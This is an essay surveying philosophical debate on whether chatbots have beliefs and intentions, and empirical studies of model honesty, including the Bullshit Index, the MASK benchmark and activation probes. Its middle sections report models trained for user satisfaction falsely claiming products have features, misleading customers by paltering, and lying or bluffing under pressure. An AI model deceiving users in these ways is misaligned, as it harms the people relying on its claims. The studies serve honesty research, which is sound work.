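Interpretationism generalises Dennett's idea. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On this theory, a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France if attributing that belief to it explains what it does across many situations, such as correcting someone who says "Lyon" or suggesting the Louvre to a user who wants a weekend in the French capital. Goldstein and Levinstein stress that the theory requires a system to have both beliefs and desires or neither. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, so a system with no desires has no beliefs.

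According to representationalism, a system believes that Paris is the capital of France only if it has an internal state that represents this and functions as a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how a researcher could check this. The researcher lists the usual functions of a belief, a desire and an intention, finds a candidate state in the model, and sees which set of functions the state performs.

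The difference matters for a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which philosophers now call Blockhead. It holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table of every sensible conversation of a certain length, which its programmers prepared in advance. It behaves as well as a person would, so an interpretationist who looks only at behaviour has to count it as a believer. Most people think it has no beliefs of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. A representationalist can explain why it has none by pointing out that each of its remarks about France is a separate entry, so nothing in the machine represents Paris and guides those remarks.

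Blockhead, an imagined machine that looks up all its replies in a table, is a serious problem for interpretationism as a theory of what belief is, but it doesn't show that chatbots lack beliefs. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with billions of weights cannot store such a table, so it must use some of the same machinery to produce many different replies. Researchers can investigate whether that machinery represents anything.

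### Do models represent the world?

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for an internal state to represent something, so Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions taken from different theories:

1. The state carries information about the world.
2. It helps to cause the system's behaviour.
3. It affects behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
4. The relations among such states mirror relations among the things they represent.
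5. A process of selection, such as evolution, produced the state because of what it does.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists did not describe the rules or the board, yet the model learned to produce legal moves. To test whether it tracked the position, the researchers trained a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activity carries information about the board.

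Even if the model's activity recorded only the moves so far, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and reconstruct the position. So the researchers altered the activity to change the colour of a square, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped Texas for California. The model's next moves changed to suit the altered board, as the second condition requires. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of the training data, the model did just as well on those games as on the others.

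For the third condition, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which GPT-4 judged whether various objects counted as mops or pencils. Like people, it gave more weight to an object's physical form and use than to its maker's purpose. For the fourth, they cite a test in which researchers showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples only from the north and east, GPT-3 could answer correctly for the south and west.

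They think training meets the fifth condition because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. They don't see why it should matter that mutations are random while changes to a model's weights are not. They also answer the objection that next-word training doesn't reward truth, arguing that representing the world can be a means of matching text, since a system that has grasped some physics will be better at predicting a physics textbook.

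Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Later researchers found that Othello-GPT works out moves from board positions partly by using thousands of narrow rules of thumb. Some models that had learned "A is B" could not work out that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that such results may make a system seem less like a mind, but suggest that its representations may be real but extremely complicated and dependent on context. Their case is probably strongest for small, well-defined domains like a game board, where researchers know exactly what the correct representation would be.

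If beliefs require desires, a system can represent a board without having beliefs about it. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, not good ones, so there is little reason to say that it wants to win. Dennett's chess program, by contrast, behaves as if it had an aim.

### Do chatbots have stable aims?

Goldstein and Levinstein leave this undecided. One doubt is that producing text hardly seems to be acting. They reply that some models control robots, and that a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite a study in which chatbots played the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 offered more as the proposer if it had already played the responder, as a person might after seeing the game from the other side.

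Coding agents are better evidence. Given a request, they break it into smaller tasks, write code in several files, run tests, and change the plan when something fails. Some write a plan first and then follow it. It is natural to say that the agent wants to fix the program, believes the fault is in a certain file, and intends to test that file next. Someone who describes the agent this way can predict quite a lot of what it will do.

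Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goal, the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its tendencies come from a mixture of training, developers' instructions and users' requests that may not form a coherent set of desires. The first seems the least important, because a taxi driver intends to reach a destination that someone else chose. The second is less of a problem for products that save notes between sessions. The third is closely related to what Goldstein and Levinstein call potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, which is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. If a system's aims change with the wording, it may not have aims at all.

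They suggest two possible answers. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so that one wants to beat the user at chess, another wants to write a good poem, and neither cares about the other's task. Or perhaps the model has one stable aim across sessions, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people without believing all of them. The second answer risks being untestable, because almost any reply could be described as pleasing the user. To support it, someone would have to say in advance what would please a particular user and then check whether the model does that.

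A related objection comes from the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that people believe something only if they could give it up in response to strong evidence. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it might seem unable to revise its beliefs in this way. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from what they read during a conversation, even if they forget it afterwards. By Helton's standard, a chatbot may therefore have beliefs that last as long as the conversation, but the information stored in its weights doesn't count as belief.

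They expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. But unstable behaviour matters to representationalists too. A state that represents Paris as the capital of France and affects the answer under one wording but not another performs only part of a belief's function.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald identified the use of made-up names as another kind of behaviour that beliefs and intentions might explain. On their account of borrowed meaning, a model's "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because the word did so in the training text. This cannot explain what a name refers to when the model made it up.

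Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had ever called him that. In a second example, which they did not test, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe the picture using those names. Both the names and the parts would then be new. They expect the model to succeed, and ask what would follow.

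If the names refer, and reference always comes from someone's intentions, then either a person has the relevant intentions or the model does. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which a person might supply them:

- *The raters in post-training.* They suspect that models without this training could do the task too.
- *The model's creators.* A thermometer can report a temperature nobody has thought of, because its makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But if two teams built identical models, and only one team meant its model for conversation, it would be odd if only that model's names referred.
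- *The user who wrote the prompt.* Yet the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had happened to generate the prompt.
- *The reader.* They find this the most promising, but a reader can interpret letters blown into the sand by the wind just as easily, and those letters mean nothing.

The case against explaining the name's reference by the user's intentions is weaker than it looks. In the actual example, a user set up a guessing game and intended the name to stand for whomever the model described. So Lederman and Mahowald have to rely on judgments about an imaginary random prompt, and a sceptic can deny that the name refers in that case.

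It's also doubtful whether the model had chosen anyone. The description fits Robespierre quite well, but Sieyès, who survived the Revolution, wrote the most famous pamphlet on the third estate. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues discuss a chatbot that plays twenty questions. It says it has thought of an object, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. That is hard to reconcile with an intention to talk about one particular thing. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning before it replies could commit itself to Robespierre by naming him in that reasoning.

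Lederman and Mahowald's own conclusion is cautious. The simplest explanation of the behaviour, they argue, is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this also predicts how it would answer further questions about her. If interpretationism is true, this is direct evidence that the model has intentions. Anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have them. In symbols, with *B* for "models have beliefs and intentions" and *I* for "interpretationism is true":

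$$P(B) = P(I)\,P(B \mid I) + P(\text{not } I)\,P(B \mid \text{not } I)$$

Suppose someone gives interpretationism a 30% chance of being true, and thinks *B* is 50% likely if interpretationism is true and 10% likely if it is false. Their overall probability for *B* is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. If the new names raise the 50% to 80% and change nothing else, the overall probability rises to 31%. This invented example shows how much the argument depends on a person's prior opinion of interpretationism.

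### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a much bolder conclusion without choosing a theory of belief at all:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. Mental capacities are connected. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
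3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever regard the first premise as a simple observation, like noticing that a colleague has answered a question. They deny being functionalists, who hold that having a mental state consists in having a state with the right role. They claim only that ChatGPT's answers are strong evidence of a mind, and they don't think Blockhead weakens that evidence. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we can reasonably conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent person could end up in the same position.

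That comparison works because innocent people rarely have knives from crime scenes. We would be less confident of Jones's guilt if we knew that Jones's job was to collect them. A sceptic can similarly say that chatbots might sound as if they understand even if they don't, because developers trained them on an enormous amount of text by people who understood what they were writing.

Cappelen and Dever also discuss someone who accepts that Claude has correctly answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They object that Claude's success would then look like a fluke. But it wouldn't be a fluke if training had made "Madrid" the most probable continuation. A pocket calculator also reliably gives correct answers, though few people would say it knows them. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a calculator doesn't understand the question, but then their argument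 depends heavily on the claim that ChatGPT does, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject.

### "It is just predicting tokens"

Cappelen and Dever call one popular reply the "just an X" fallacy. The mistake, as in Millière and Buckner's "redescription fallacy", is to treat a true description as a complete one. For example, a hundred-dollar note is made of cotton and linen fibres, but it is still worth a hundred dollars.

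A more careful sceptic would add that token prediction explains everything a chatbot does, so there is no need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) say in *Deflating Deflationism* that arguments of this kind must pass two tests. The explanation in terms of prediction must be incompatible with the one in terms of beliefs, and it must be the better of the two.

Many of these arguments do poorly on the first test. Brain cells explain why someone reaches for an umbrella, and so does the belief that it is raining. Most people accept both explanations. A sceptic who thinks the two kinds of explanation compete in a chatbot has to say why they don't compete in a person. Grzankowski and colleagues add that "predicting the next token" covers many tasks. A system might well have to do some logic to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" correctly,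 or it might have memorised the sentence. We can't tell which just from knowing that the task is prediction.

On the second test, sceptics usually say their explanation is simpler. But simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and "it predicts tokens" fits anything a chatbot could output, so it doesn't help us predict which questions the chatbot will get wrong. The claim that a chatbot can reason about what other people believe is riskier and more useful, because it implies that the chatbot will succeed on other problems of the same kind.

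Such predictions sometimes fail. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle said the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two" without noticing that the question should say Noah. One such mistake doesn't show that people or models can't reason, though Grzankowski and colleagues accept that enough failures would be evidence that they can't.

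### Whose beliefs are they?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes a way to describe chatbots without first settling what belief is. He treats the systems that people talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief that Paris is the capital of France if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists say that this is all a belief is, but Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

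Chalmers admits that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, so the term misses what is different about modern chatbots. But the difference appears when someone uses these attributions to predict behaviour. ELIZA mostly turned people's statements back into questions by matching keywords, so a user who expected it to use what it had found out would soon be disappointed. A description of its few rules predicts its behaviour better. A long list of quasi-beliefs about geography, cooking and tax law does help predict how a modern chatbot will respond.

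Chalmers attributes these quasi-beliefs to the *thread*, the series of processing steps linked by one conversation, in which each step receives the history of the ones before. The weights are an unlikely candidate because by themselves they are only stored numbers. A particular computer is also unsuitable, since it may serve many users at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to different computers. On this view, two people using the same model at the same time are talking to two quasi-agents. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which one human body has two separate streams of memory.

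A thread survives a change of model halfway through a conversation, as long as the new model receives the history. Congdon imagines two companies' models taking turns to produce single tokens, expects that the result would still be coherent, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist for only one token at a time. That seems too short to be useful, because a quasi-belief shows itself across many replies. A more awkward case for Chalmers is a user who edits an earlier message and continues both versions of the conversation. The thread then has two continuations, and it isn't obvious which is the original quasi-agent. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* discusses a related worry of the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that users are under the illusion of talking to someone who persists.

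Even within one thread, a chatbot can play different characters. Shanahan writes that language models can role-play "a whole distribution of characters" at the same time. Congdon points out that a chatbot's quasi-beliefs may reverse immediately if a user tells it to act as a villain. He concludes that "belief" is an unhelpful word for something a single prompt can overturn, and prefers to say that models predict and steer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, notes that people dispute whether models have beliefs and goals because they can play so many roles. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance useful for language models but warns that their beliefs are far less stable than those of people or animals. A model may also take a description of a situation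 as an instruction to play a part in it.

An actor who plays a villain also reverses what he says, but he keeps his own beliefs and uses them to remember his lines and find the stage door. A chatbot may do something similar. Suppose a user asks it to play a tourist who thinks that Lyon is the capital of France. If it keeps up the mistake, plans a sensible route when the user pauses the game to ask for one, and then says "Paris" when the game is over, the best explanation may be that it had the right answer available all along. If it repeats the mistake after the game, it is harder to say what the chatbot believes apart from the role. The comparison is limited because the actor has a life offstage, whereas the helpful assistant that users normally meet may be just another character, one that post-training has made the default.

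### Beliefs without consciousness

None of these positions implies that chatbots are conscious. Interpretationists think that people have beliefs because of how they behave, not because of how their experiences feel, so on their view a chatbot could have beliefs whether or not it feels anything. Cappelen and Dever's argument is also neutral about consciousness, and Chalmers's quasi-beliefs need not involve any mental states.

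Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be reasonable to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots, because on some theories these states require relatively little. They urge more caution about conscious experience, because models are trained on a great deal of text in which people describe their feelings, and this training may fully explain why a model outputs "I am in pain". In this case the explanation from training does compete with an explanation that appeals to an inner state.

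Some philosophers hold that thoughts are about things only because of conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein set such theories aside because it is hard to tell whether an AI system could satisfy them. A philosopher who accepts such a theory can agree that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board and that a coding agent behaves just as if it had a plan, but still deny that either has beliefs unless it is conscious.

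## Experiments on whether models say what they represent as true

People who disagree about whether chatbots have beliefs can still test whether a model's claims match the information it was given, or the answer it gives when it isn't pressed for a different one. These tests bear on Frankfurt's charge more directly than error counts do.

### The Bullshit Index

The index in *Machine Bullshit* compares a model's claims with its beliefs. For each statement in a set, *p* is the probability the model puts on the statement being true. The model's claim, *y*, is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The Bullshit Index is

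$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. The model's average belief is μ₁ for the statements it claims are true and μ₀ for the ones it claims are false. The standard deviation of all its beliefs is σ, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so that σ is about 0.35. Its score then depends on what it claims:

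| Claims | μ₁ − μ₀ | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, no, yes, no | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.7 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | none | undefined | undefined |

A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes gets the same low score as a sincere one. This fits Frankfurt's contrast between lying and bullshit, and the sign of *r* distinguishes the liar from the sincere speaker. The last row is a problem for the index, because a salesman who says yes to every question gets no score even though he is a very good example of indifference to truth.

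The index also depends on how a model's beliefs are spread. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model honestly says yes whenever a belief is above 0.5, its index is 0.13, not zero. So a change in one model's index on the same questions is easier to interpret than a single score.

### A shop assistant trained to please

In the main experiment, a customer in an imaginary online shop is choosing between three products and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot can see a list of each product's features, but the customer cannot. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the required feature was listed as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. This gave 3,600 versions in total. Another language model read the chatbot's replies and recorded what the chatbot claimed about the feature.

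The researchers compared two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after training for user satisfaction. The trained versions came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The training rewarded the models for conversations that left customers satisfied at the time, before the customers found out whether the product met their requirement. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. To check these simulated customers against human judgment, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the majority always preferred the same shop as the simulated customer.

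The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the chatbot's list said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the list didn't specify the feature, the share of replies that admitted uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way.

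To measure belief, the researchers asked the model whether the product had the feature and recorded the probability of the first token of its answer. After training, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, and the model claimed much more often that a product had a feature even when it still gave that feature a low probability. *Machine Bullshit* concludes that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, and had mostly not become confused about them.

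Claiming that a product has an unspecified feature is what people would normally call bluffing, while claiming that it has a feature listed as missing looks more like lying. *Machine Bullshit* reports a stronger effect on the bluffs, which is correct if the comparison uses odds. But false claims about missing features grew nearly sixfold, compared with fourfold for those about unspecified features, so which effect is stronger depends on the measure.

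The timing of the feedback mattered a great deal. Liang and colleagues also trained models on feedback that simulated customers gave after learning whether the product met their requirement, and then had 200 people try both kinds of chatbot. Right after the conversation, the average ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on later feedback. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the ratings were 2.65 for immediate feedback and 3.71 for later feedback. The regret rates, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, were 64% and 23%. Training on later feedback did not prevent every false claim. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model had them too. The customer would have been happy with the dishwasher and had no way of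 knowing about the cheaper one.

### Misleading truths and step-by-step reasoning

A speaker can also mislead people without saying anything false. In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The cheapest cleaner cost $268, but its filter type was unspecified. Another cleaner with a HEPA filter cost $302. Before the satisfaction training, the model recommended the $302 cleaner. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 one, saying it "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that it had no information about the filter.

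*Machine Bullshit* calls this *paltering* and groups it with empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. To measure the harm, the researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product that failed the requirement, to 1, for the cheapest product that met it. Before the training, paltering lowered the score by 0.49 on average, about as much as an unverified claim. After the training, it lowered the score by 0.89, while the effect of unverified claims hardly changed. The index would miss much of this, because a model can palter while making only claims it believes.

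The paper also introduces BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, each with four sets of background information and six kinds of question. In one scenario, a chatbot has to sell a used car whose engine misfires. When asked to reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini produced more empty rhetoric (up 20.9%) and more paltering (up 11.5%). With the same instruction, most models used fewer weasel words, while unverified claims rose for some models and fell for others. Telling a chatbot to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's had a more consistent effect, increasing all four kinds of bullshit.

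These counts are less reliable than the results from the shop. Another language model, o3-mini, judged the replies, and when 1,200 people judged a sample of them, they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.03, for weasel words, to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The index is also hard to interpret on BullshitEval, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, values that would suggest almost complete indifference to truth. The researchers included only scenarios with an unfavourable fact and recorded whether the chatbot disclosed it, so all the statements were true according to the model's instructions. If a model believes all of them about equally, its beliefs vary very little, which leaves little for its replies to track. A model that disclosed every fact would have an undefined index.

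### What the shop experiment can show

The models in the shop were small and are now old, and commercial developers reward many things besides a customer's satisfaction at the end of a chat. The measure of belief is also crude. The question allowed only "yes" or "no", even when the list didn't specify the feature, and *Machine Bullshit* acknowledges that first-token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

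A sceptic can also object that the index presupposes beliefs, which these systems don't have. That would undermine the index but not the table of claims, which compares what the chatbot said with what was on its list. A thermometer can track the temperature without believing anything, and in the same sense the model tracked the list less well after the training. The association between the list and the model's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1.

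This matters for Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument that next-word prediction makes ChatGPT indifferent to truth. The model had already been trained on next-word prediction when the experiment began, and its claims then followed the list fairly well. Training for immediate satisfaction weakened the connection, much as DeVilling's account of "structural indifference" would predict. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of next-word prediction, because the earlier model already replied like a polite shop assistant and may have had some chat training. But it does show that the same network can be more or less indifferent to truth depending on what people reward.

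### Is there one belief behind the answers?

The index and most tests of honesty depend on the assumption that one answer from a model can reveal what it believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this assumption in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The cases concerned whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

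From some of a model's answers about a case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief, *z*, and used it to predict the other answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a + b\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with *b* above zero, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, the test would be too easy, because a single number could encode any pattern of answers at all.

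The predictions put 80–95% of pairs of answers from the most capable models in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, but were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. Telling a model to act if the probability is above one third is equivalent to telling it that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or to offering it a bet that wins two points or loses one. The strongest models mostly acted the same way regardless of the wording, while weaker models often did not and tended to need more certainty before placing a bet.

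Goldstein and Levinstein thought that this kind of instability might be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. These results reduce that threat for capable models, at least in decisions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder note that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. Their questions also gave the models no reason to mislead anyone. So the results suggest that a capable model has something stable for its claims to match, but not that its claims will match it when the model has a reason to mislead.

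For the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full method, which supports tests that rely on asking. But two runs of the same model can reach different beliefs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models gave afterwards depended on which piece of reasoning they had just written. So the belief a researcher elicits in one conversation may differ from the one behind a statement in another.

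### Separating honesty from accuracy

Scale Labs notes that a very knowledgeable model could get a perfect score on a test of accuracy and still be willing to deceive users. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure accuracy and honesty separately. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about the fact several times with a neutral prompt and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They use a separate prompt to pressure the model to say something false. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate if the belief is false, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but inaccurate.

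*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists several kinds of prompts that pressure a model to state falsehoods. Some invite the model to stand by a falsehood it has already produced, to invent statistics, or to continue a draft that contains false claims. Others ask directly for disinformation.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available in early 2025. Of the ten whose figures they highlight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

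The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasive answers also count as honest. No model told the truth outright in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded the question or shown no consistent belief in at least 27%.

Later Claude models have done much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of results from Anthropic, gives honesty rates of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic used the original scoring, these models lied in roughly 5–11% of cases. Ren and colleagues suggested that differences in honesty came more from design choices and fine-tuning than from capability, and the large improvement across Anthropic's models fits that explanation.

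It's debatable how much of this is really lying. The traditional definition of lying, which Ren and colleagues adopt, also requires an intention to be believed. They built situations in which someone could plausibly use the text to deceive people, but they didn't check whether the model intended its statements to be believed. A model that drafts a false press release on request isn't necessarily trying to deceive the person who asked for it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) therefore treats a request for disinformation as a matter of harmlessness, not honesty towards the user. Its training method halved the lies that two reasoning models told about facts when prompted to play a persona, but reduced the disinformation they wrote by only a quarter.

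The same work shows that a low rate of lying can be misleading. Another version of the training also produced low rates in one model, but that model never finished its reasoning in 32% of cases under pressure, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had not been asked.

Pressure can also make a model bluff about questions that have no answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested seven models on rating a speaker's pain from a transcript. When the transcript contained evidence of pain, six of the seven were well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.02–0.07. Under pressure from an authority, however, some models gave confident ratings to sentences that had nothing to do with pain. One such sentence, "10 inches", got a pain score of 10 with full confidence, though other models declined to rate it. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions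 may therefore still fail to admit ignorance when someone insists on an answer.

The wording of the pressure also makes a big difference. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared a standard script with 12 others that two people had written independently. With the new scripts, three small models gave way less often, by 13, 22 and 29 percentage points on average. For one of these models, individual scripts ranged from 22 points less effective than the standard one to 8 points more effective. A score from one set of prompts measures how a model responds to those prompts, and a claim about its honesty in general would need a much wider range of them.

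### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

Whether a false press release counts as a lie depends partly on whether the writer is asserting its contents. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it could easily be true, since it often rains without people knowing. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it, so the speaker presents themselves as believing that it is raining and then denies believing it.

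Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand this in *Assertion and Belief*. They chose 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and built three sentences from each. One ended "but I don't believe that", another "but that's okay", and the third "but it isn't", which is a plain contradiction. Twelve models then judged whether each sentence made sense when a character called Robin said it sincerely. Eleven were open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5.

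Overall the models ranked Moore's sentences between the sensible ones and the contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud is not asserting it. The classroom setting raised the models' acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. It raised acceptance of ordinary sensible sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models' judgments therefore depended on how Robin was using the words as well as on the words.

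Zheng and colleagues then looked at how the models reach these judgments. They asked each model what Robin would be likely to say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situation she was probably in, given what she had said. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but it frightens her and she believes it is not safe. Most models predicted that she would say it was not safe, in line with a rule that people assert only what they believe. Most also ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given that sentence as something Robin had said, the same models often gave the walkway situation as a possible explanation.

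Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. They then accepted a situation as a possible explanation for Moore's sentence in 27–58% of the cases where they would not have expected the sentence, depending on the model family. In their reasoning, the models tended to state a rule about assertion, and the Qwen models and Haiku usually mentioned Moore by name. When the sentence came without any context, the models went straight from the rule to rejecting the sentence in 70% of the reasoning texts. None of the texts included an inference from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

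That conclusion may be too strong. A listener who hears an odd remark has to explain it somehow, even if they would never have predicted it. People might show the same mismatch, but nobody gave them this part of the test. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its answer, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment tests how models judge Robin's sentences, not whether they assert only what they themselves believe. Chatbots can easily get into Moore's position. One might tell a user that the capital of France is Paris and later, when asked about itself, say that it has no beliefs. Together, these replies amount to "The capital of France is Paris, but I don't believe that." Someone who thinks the chatbot is only producing words, like Robin reading from her worksheet, will find nothing absurd in this, but anyone who thinks it sincerely asserted both things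 has to explain how it could.

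## Studies of the internal states of models

A chatbot's statements about its own beliefs are weak evidence of whether it has any, because it learned from people's writing what such statements usually say. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text, for states that function as beliefs or intentions.

### Reading activations and changing them

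To find out whether a model registers truth, researchers use probes like the one that recovered the board position from Othello-GPT. They label a set of statements as true or false, record the vector *h* at the end of each statement, and look for a list of weights *w* that makes

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The product *w*·*h* measures how far the activation lies in one particular direction, which is why people speak of a "truth direction". The usual score, called AUC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the probe gets every pair backwards.

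A high probe score shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although the sequence requires no planning. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers also change its activations. In patching, they copy an activation from one run of a model into another. In steering, they add a vector that pushes the activation in a chosen direction. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California was such an intervention.

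### Is there a signal for truth?

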